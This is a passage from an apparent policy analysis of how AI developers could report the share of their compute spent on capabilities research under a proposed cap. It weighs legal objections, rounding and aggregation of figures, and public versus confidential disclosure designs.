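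Publication might also encourage the race that the cap is supposed to slow. A developer that spends 40% of its compute on capabilities research may decide to spend more when it learns that a rival spends 64%. But if the figures stay secret, it may assume that the rival spends 80% and react even more strongly. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a cap is in force. If a developer reports 14% under a 15% cap, its rivals can see that they won't fall behind by complying. Without a cap, rivals that see a reported 64% may try to exceed it. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish allocations before any cap exists, so the first reports would carry this risk. One solution would be to keep the reports confidential until the cap takes effect.

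### Free speech and the right to compute

In the United States, a developer could argue that a compulsory public report violates its right to free speech. Courts generally allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements about products and services, but are stricter about statements that involve opinion. In 2015 a federal appeals court let regulators require companies to report on minerals from a war zone, but did not let them make companies say that their products had "not been found" to be conflict free. In 2024 another appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other contested categories.

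A date or a number of GPU-hours looks more like an ordinary fact than those labels. The category "capabilities research" is harder to defend because reasonable people disagree about which experiments belong in it. The law could reduce the risk by defining its categories precisely and having the regulator announce any breach, so the developer would not have to condemn itself. Confidential filing would still compel the developer to speak, but not to address the public in words it disputes. No court appears to have decided how these principles apply to a compute-use report.

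State right-to-compute laws may be another obstacle. In 2025 Montana became the first state to enact one, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Its Right to Compute Act requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for state legislators, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills, while Idaho's had stalled.

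The wording of Montana's right-to-compute Act threatens a cap or an idle-hour rule much more than a reporting duty, because reporting does not stop anyone from using a chip. A developer could still argue that an expensive reporting duty amounts to a restriction, and a confidential filing of a few totals would be easier to defend as narrowly tailored than publication of every job. The Act's practical effect is limited because a state statute can't override a valid federal law, and Montana's legislature could amend the Act. Right-to-compute laws would matter most if the federal government did nothing and states tried to build a common system on their own.

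### Delaying, rounding and combining the figures

A regulator could delay publishing figures until they are less useful to competitors. But a developer that ignored the cap and used 66% of its compute could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, so with a three-month delay, the public would see the first report well after the run had ended. The delay should therefore apply only to the public version. The regulator would still need its copy every two weeks and the power to stop the run.

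Rounding hides small changes in a developer's research plans, but it can also hide a breach. If the regulator rounds to the nearest 5%, a true share of 17.4% appears as 15%. The developer in the earlier examples would be about 0.8 million GPU-hours over its allowance, but readers would think it had complied. Rounding up avoids this, because shares above 10% and up to 15% would appear as 15%, and any share above 15% would appear as at least 20%.

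Combining several developers' figures protects each of them better but is of little use for enforcement. If five developers have equal amounts of compute, four report 10% and the fifth reports 35%, the average is 15%, which hides the one developer that is far over the cap. Combining the figures might not even keep them secret, because according to the United Nations brief, only a few companies have this much computing power. If only two developers report, each can work out the other's share by subtracting its own. Combined figures are better for showing how the whole industry is changing.

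### Three designs compared

Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents reports that 14% of its compute went to capabilities research in a fortnight. Its auditor believes that another project, which used 2.5%, belongs in the same category. Counting it would bring the share to 16.5%, about 0.5 million GPU-hours above the 15% cap. The disputed project tests a training method that rivals don't know about. The table compares three ways to disclose these facts.

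| | Full publication | Public totals, confidential details | Confidential filing, published audit opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public reads | All research jobs and sites, the reported 14% and the disputed 2.5% | The reported 14% and the disputed 2.5% | The auditor could not confirm compliance |
| What rivals learn | The new training method | The size of the dispute | That there is a dispute |
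| What an employee can contradict | Any false entry | A false total | A false claim of compliance |
| What happens if the regulator does nothing | Anyone can examine the evidence and object | Readers can see that a possible breach of 1.5 points remains open | Readers can see only that the auditor's doubt remains |

Full publication gives outsiders the best chance of settling the dispute, but it could defeat the purpose of the cap, because rivals could copy the new method and make more capable models with the same compute. Real safety research would be an exception. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed that developers publish such work, so a developer that called a project safety research but refused to publish the results would give the regulator a reason to doubt the label.

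Publishing only an audit opinion protects secrets best, but readers must trust the auditor. If the auditor had accepted the developer's classification, the public would have read only that the developer complied. Readers could not tell whether the developer was using 2% or 14.9% of its compute for capabilities research, or whether that share was rising. Opinions published by auditors like Gujarat's, whom the plants chose and paid, would have misled everyone. An opinion alone might be enough for a simple ceiling on training compute, where the auditor compares two numbers, but it is too weak for a share cap, which depends heavily on judgment.

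For a share cap, the best arrangement is to publish totals and keep the details confidential. The statute should list the minimum the regulator must publish, including late reports, unresolved disputes and the date of its decision on each. If the regulator could choose what to release, as the Interstate Commerce Commission could with joint rates, it might keep its own failures secret. A few outside reviewers, bound by confidentiality, could also examine the job logs and report to legislators on whether the regulator was doing its work.

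A developer could be required to show its employees more than it shows the public. Mill owners had to post their hours where workers could read them, and a developer could similarly have to show staff the full breakdown it files, including the idle and customer shares. An engineer might notice that the report lists her busy cluster as idle, which neither a published research share nor an audit opinion would reveal. Some of these figures would leak, but that would do far less damage than a leak of the log.

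Better proof systems could eventually reduce the conflict between trust and secrecy, but they are not an alternative yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a pause in training are not ready to deploy.

### Deciding whether to slow down at all

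Public information is useful beyond enforcement because people still disagree about whether a cap would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry especially that governments would regulate badly. They still want much more disclosure because they think the government and the public could be caught unprepared if automated research suddenly accelerated.

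They recommend that companies generally publish information about the science of AI progress, AI's ability to automate research tasks, each company's progress towards automation, its management of the risks, and the principles it trains models to follow. Companies might share some especially sensitive facts, such as breakthroughs unknown to foreign companies, only with the government. They consider the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable", because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures.

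However, Fist and colleagues would not legally require companies to publish most of this. They would limit mandates to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how models should behave. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, divides public and confidential reporting in a similar way to the state laws. Developers would have to explain in a public framework how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. They would also have to send confidential summaries of internal risks to the Department of Commerce and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

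A compute-reporting mandate would probably go beyond their recommendations, at least until the risks were clearer. Their caution is reasonable if a mandate would create an agency that favoured a few large companies, one of the outcomes they want to avoid. But voluntary disclosure is biased, because companies with reassuring figures have the most reason to publish them. New York employers seem to have published their bias audits selectively too, even though the law required publication. Legislators who relied on voluntary reports might underestimate how much compute companies used for automated research and conclude that a cap was unnecessary.
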